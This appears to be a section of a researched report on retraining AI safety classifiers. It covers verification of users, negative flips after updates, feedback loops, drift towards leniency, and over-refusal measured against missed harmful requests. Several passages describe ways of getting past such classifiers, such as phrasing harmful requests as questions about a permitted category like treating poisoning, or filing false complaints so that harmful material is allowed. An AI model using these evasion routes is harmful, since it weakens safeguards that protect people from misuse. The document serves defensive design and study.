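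Verifying users, as Anthropic does for some researchers, is one such way. Suppose answering one harmful sender is as bad as blocking 1,000 harmless ones, and 900 of the 998 harmless senders can prove that they work in a suitable laboratory. If neither harmful sender can, the system can answer those 900 and block the other 100 people, which reduces the number of harmless senders blocked from 998 to 98. But if one of the harmful senders also has credentials, answering the verified group would be worse than blocking its 900 harmless members, so the system would do better to block everyone again.

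Wybitul argues that developers can improve on the present situation by offering verification only for requests they would otherwise refuse. This would give legitimate users another option and need not reduce safety if the checks deter nearly all attackers, but for some requests a single miss could do great harm. The proposal, which the paper doesn't test, would use identity checks costing under $2 a person for moderate risks and professional certificates for high ones. Wybitul estimates that requiring verification for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries. The drawbacks are that the system would tie people's names to their questions and that researchers in some countries can't get the certificates.

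### What an exception lets through

Each exception for a harmless category gives attackers a new way to describe a harmful request. If a classifier learns to pass questions about treating pesticide poisoning, someone who wants to poison people has a reason to phrase the request as a question about treatment. The earlier attack tests probably contain few requests of this kind, because nobody had much reason to write them. The new version could pass all the old tests and still be easier to get around than the previous one.

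*Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) calls this type of error a robustness negative flip, meaning that the old model resisted manipulation of a particular input and the new one doesn't. To find such cases, the developer needs people who know which exceptions it has added to run new attack tests after each round. This can be a lot of work. Testers spent an estimated 3,000 hours on Anthropic's prototype, so it may be more practical to add exceptions in batches than to release one every week.

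An experiment with answering models shows how large the cost in misses can be. *OPIUM* (2026) studies steering, which changes a model's internal activations as it answers, in this case to make it refuse more. The paper's own method tries to keep the extra refusals away from harmless requests. These are the results for the model Qwen2.5-7B:

| Version | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests fully answered |
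|---|---|---|
| No steering | 32.5% | 56.3% |
| Ordinary steering towards refusal | 14.1% | 38.4% |
| OPIUM | 27.5% | 61.3% |

OPIUM more than reversed the over-refusal that ordinary steering had caused, but it lost nearly three-quarters of the protection that steering had added. It still did better than the unsteered model on both over-refusal and protection, by 16 prompts out of about 320 in each test. On Llama-3.1-8B, it raised the share of harmless requests that were fully answered by only two percentage points, from 39% to 41%.

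A classifier that gets better at separating harmful from harmless requests can reduce both false positives and misses. Yih, Goodman and Hulten (2006) showed this with spam filters that had to keep false positives very rare. One of their methods gave legitimate mail more weight in training. The other used a first filter to find the messages that mattered most at low false-positive rates, then trained a second filter on those. At the same false-positive rate, missed spam fell by up to 20% for one type of filter and 40% for another.

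Retraining on past false positives works for errors that come from poor training data, but not for identical requests from different people. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026), a study of what people ask chatbots about security, found some requests to polish a scammer's phishing email and others to write a reply that wastes the scammer's time. It recommends evaluating over-refusal and resistance to misuse together, because improving only one makes the other worse.

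### Requests that used to work

A retrained classifier can be better on average and still get some requests wrong that the old one got right. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, called these errors negative flips. A positive flip is the reverse, an old error that the new model corrects. As shares of all items,

change in error rate = negative flips − positive flips

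The average doesn't show how many people an update has hurt. *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* (2025) gives an example of two updates that change the average equally, although one has negative flips on one item in ten and the other on three in ten.

In the earlier comparison of two classifiers on the same traffic, the new version removed 330 false positives but blocked 35 harmless requests that the old version had allowed. If one of those requests is part of a company's nightly automated job, the company may reasonably see the update as a step backward.

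Some negative flips result from chance in training. Yan and colleagues compared two image classifiers that had the same design and training data but different random starting values. Both were right 78.3% of the time, but they disagreed on 10.4% of the images, which implies about 5.2% negative flips if one replaced the other. Replacing a much older, weaker design with one of these still produced 3% negative flips.

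Newer work finds the same problem in language models. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) tested five updates of small open models on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test. Accuracy rose in four of the five, yet the new models got wrong 25% to 29% of the questions their predecessors had answered correctly. That is 7% to 12% of all questions, the measure Yan and colleagues use. All the models got fewer than half of the questions right, so some of the lost answers may have been lucky guesses. These updates were also much bigger changes than one round of retraining a classifier.

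Small updates aren't necessarily safer. *MUSCLE* (2024) found more negative flips when the new model was only slightly better than the old one. A monthly retraining round that adds a few harmless categories may produce a similarly small improvement.

Developers can reduce negative flips during training by penalizing departures from the old model's outputs, with more weight on examples the old model got right. When Yan and colleagues tested this by retraining the same design, negative flips fell from 6.44% to 2.35%, while the overall error rate rose only from 30.29% to 30.47%. A simpler method, giving the examples the old model got right more weight in ordinary training, barely helped on one dataset and increased negative flips from 7.77% to 11.07% on another. For a safety classifier, the penalty would have to exclude the known false positives, or it would preserve the errors the developer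 is trying to remove.

Another option is to keep the old version and block only what both versions flag. This would remove the 35 new false positives, but it would also miss the 15 harmful exchanges that only the new version catches. Sheng and Lu tried something similar by sending the old model the 10% of questions that the new model was most likely to have started getting wrong. This clearly raised accuracy in only one of three tests, because the old model got some of those questions wrong when the new one would have answered them correctly.

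### Looking where errors have turned up before

The retraining loop learns only from errors that someone observes, and past decisions affect which ones those are. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) studies this problem in software that uses crime records to decide where to send police. In its model, an officer visits one of two areas each day, with probability proportional to the number of crimes recorded in each. If the officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to one area and 11% of visits to the other, the model eventually sends the officer only to the second. Each visit can add records only for the area visited, so a slight difference keeps growing.

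Reports from residents help because they come from both areas wherever the officer goes. If reports and the officer's own discoveries have equal weight, the researchers' formula gives the second area 53.6% of visits in the long run, close to the 52.4% its share of crime would justify. This assumes residents in both areas report crime at the true rate.

A developer would recreate this problem by assigning reviewers to whichever subjects had produced the most false positives. If biology got nearly all the review time, nearly all the new corrections would come from biology too, even if chemistry had almost as many errors. To correct for this, Ensign and colleagues give less weight to discoveries in areas that police visit more often. Auditors do the same when they weight each error by the inverse of its chance of being reviewed.

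The theory applies only in part to a classifier's own decisions. In policing, finding a crime leads to more visits to the same place. But when reviewers find a false positive and the developer retrains on it, the classifier flags that category less, so reviewers will see fewer such requests. False positives therefore tend to correct themselves instead of escalating. The theory's assumption that nobody learns anything about places the system doesn't look still applies, and for a classifier those places are the requests it lets through.

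### When users react to the classifier

People also change what they ask in response to the classifier. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, studied models that influence the data they later learn from. They showed that repeated retraining settles on a stable model if

ε < γ / β

Here ε measures how strongly the data react to a change in the model, γ measures how sharply the training loss curves around its lowest point, and β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change. If the data react too strongly, retraining may never produce a stable model. For example, attackers might move into a category whenever the classifier allows it and leave whenever the classifier blocks it. Requests in that category would then be mostly harmful while it was allowed and mostly harmless while it was blocked, so each round of retraining would reverse the last.

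A stable model also isn't necessarily good. It could be a bad one if missing a harmful request counts as 100 times worse than blocking a harmless one, and most biologists stop using a system that blocks their subject.

| Classifier's current decision | Biology requests | Harmful ones | Cost of allowing all | Cost of blocking all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 2,000 | 2 | 200 | 1,998 |
| Block | 102 | 2 | 200 | 100 |

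Retraining will keep whichever decision about biology the classifier starts with. If it starts by allowing biology, allowing has the lower loss on the traffic it receives. If it starts by blocking biology, so few harmless users remain that blocking has the lower loss. However, the average loss per request is about 0.1 when the classifier allows biology and 0.98 when it blocks it.

Not all of the theory's assumptions hold for safety classifiers. Large neural networks don't have the bowl-shaped loss that the proof requires. The theory also assumes that the same model always attracts the same traffic, but attackers keep learning. Most importantly, it assumes that all the data is correctly labeled, while a developer usually has labels mainly for flagged requests. The assumption that people react only weakly to changes in the model is more plausible for ordinary users, who probably ask about their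 homework or symptoms much as before. Generating training examples from a written constitution should also weaken the feedback, because live traffic then affects only the developer's choice of categories.

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, gives a more optimistic answer. He assumes that the outcome depends partly on a signal *f*\*, which the model can't affect, and partly on the model's own last prediction *f*ₜ. With a penalty δ on large predictions, the next model is

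*f*ₜ₊₁ = (α*f*\* + β*f*ₜ) / (1 + δ)

In this formula, α is the strength of the signal and β is the strength of the feedback. If α is 1, β is 2 and there is no penalty, the effect of the starting model doubles every round. With a penalty δ of 4, the effect shrinks by 60% every round, and the predictions settle at a third of *f*\*. Because the predictions have the right pattern at the wrong scale, a classifier trained this way would need a new threshold.

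The outlook for safety classifiers is encouraging because the written policy determines whether a request is harmful, whatever score the classifier gave it, so the signal should be strong compared with the feedback from the classifier's effect on its future data. Where the data react strongly and the signal is weak, *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) states that a single stable model may not exist. It also proves, without assumptions about how people react, that algorithms that update continually can still achieve a form of stability.

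Hardt allows the model to change how often each kind of request arrives, but every kind has to keep appearing in the data. A loop that labels only flagged requests violates this condition. Once the classifier consistently allows a category, that category gets no new labels, and the developer won't find out if allowing it was a mistake.

### Drift towards leniency

Jiang, Jiang and Pacchiano (2020) proved in *Learning the Truth From Only One Side of the Story* that a model that learns only from the cases it accepts can repeat a mistake indefinitely. In one example, a bank learns whether applicants repay only if it grants them loans. If its model wrongly rejects one type of applicant, the bank may never discover the error. For a safety classifier retrained only on requests it blocked, the unobserved errors are the harmful requests it let through. The proof assumes that the rejected type shares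 no features with the others, so no other data can correct the model. Harmful requests that a classifier misses usually share features with requests it still flags, which makes a permanent error less likely but doesn't rule it out.

Reviewers' mistakes can make a classifier more lenient over time, even if the reviewers lean towards strictness. Suppose that each month they wrongly judge 20% of the flagged harmless categories to be harmful and 5% of the flagged harmful categories to be harmless. A harmless category that they misjudge stays flagged and is reviewed again the next month. If their mistakes are independent, it has only a 0.8% chance of still being blocked after three reviews. But when they misjudge a harmful category, it goes into the training data as harmless and the classifier stops flagging it, so nobody reviews it again. The classifier would allow 40% of the harmful categories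 after ten months and 64% after 20 months. This example is deliberately extreme because it assumes that nobody discovers the missed categories in any other way.

User feedback also overrepresents false positives. *Civil Society in the Loop* (2025), which describes a tool for monitoring Telegram channels, notes that people are more likely to comment on a label when they disagree with it. Users have a reason to complain when a classifier blocks a harmless request, but usually not when they get a harmful answer. People can also file false complaints to get harmful material allowed, or plant text that makes a classifier block other people's harmless work. Reviewers should therefore check each complaint against the policy before anyone trains on it.

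The best protection is to look for misses as deliberately as for false positives. *DriftGuard* (2026), a system for moderating toxic comments, monitors for changes in harmful language. When it updates its classifier, it selects difficult examples that include likely misses, mainly so that it keeps catching toxic content. OpenAI also includes some randomly chosen texts in the live traffic it selects. Jiang and colleagues recommend collecting labels where the model is least certain. With their method, halving the average loss takes about four times as much data, compared with eight times when learning once from a fixed sample. A bank has to risk money on uncertain loans to get those labels, but a classifier's developer only has to pay someone to read the requests.

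Even selective reports can provide some firm evidence. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026) point out in *Accounting for Trust and Safety* that a platform got at least as many removals wrong as it reversed on appeal, whoever chose to appeal. If a platform reversed 47,000 of a million removals, and all the reversals were justified, at least 4.7% of the removals were wrong. If it had promised an error rate of at most 3%, it broke that promise unless more than 36% of the reversals were unjustified.

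Confirmed reports of harmful posts that a platform left up give a similar minimum for the number of harmful posts it missed. This works on social media because anyone who sees a harmful post can report it. In a private chat, often only the person who asked for a harmful answer sees it, so reports could stay near zero however many harmful requests the classifier misses.
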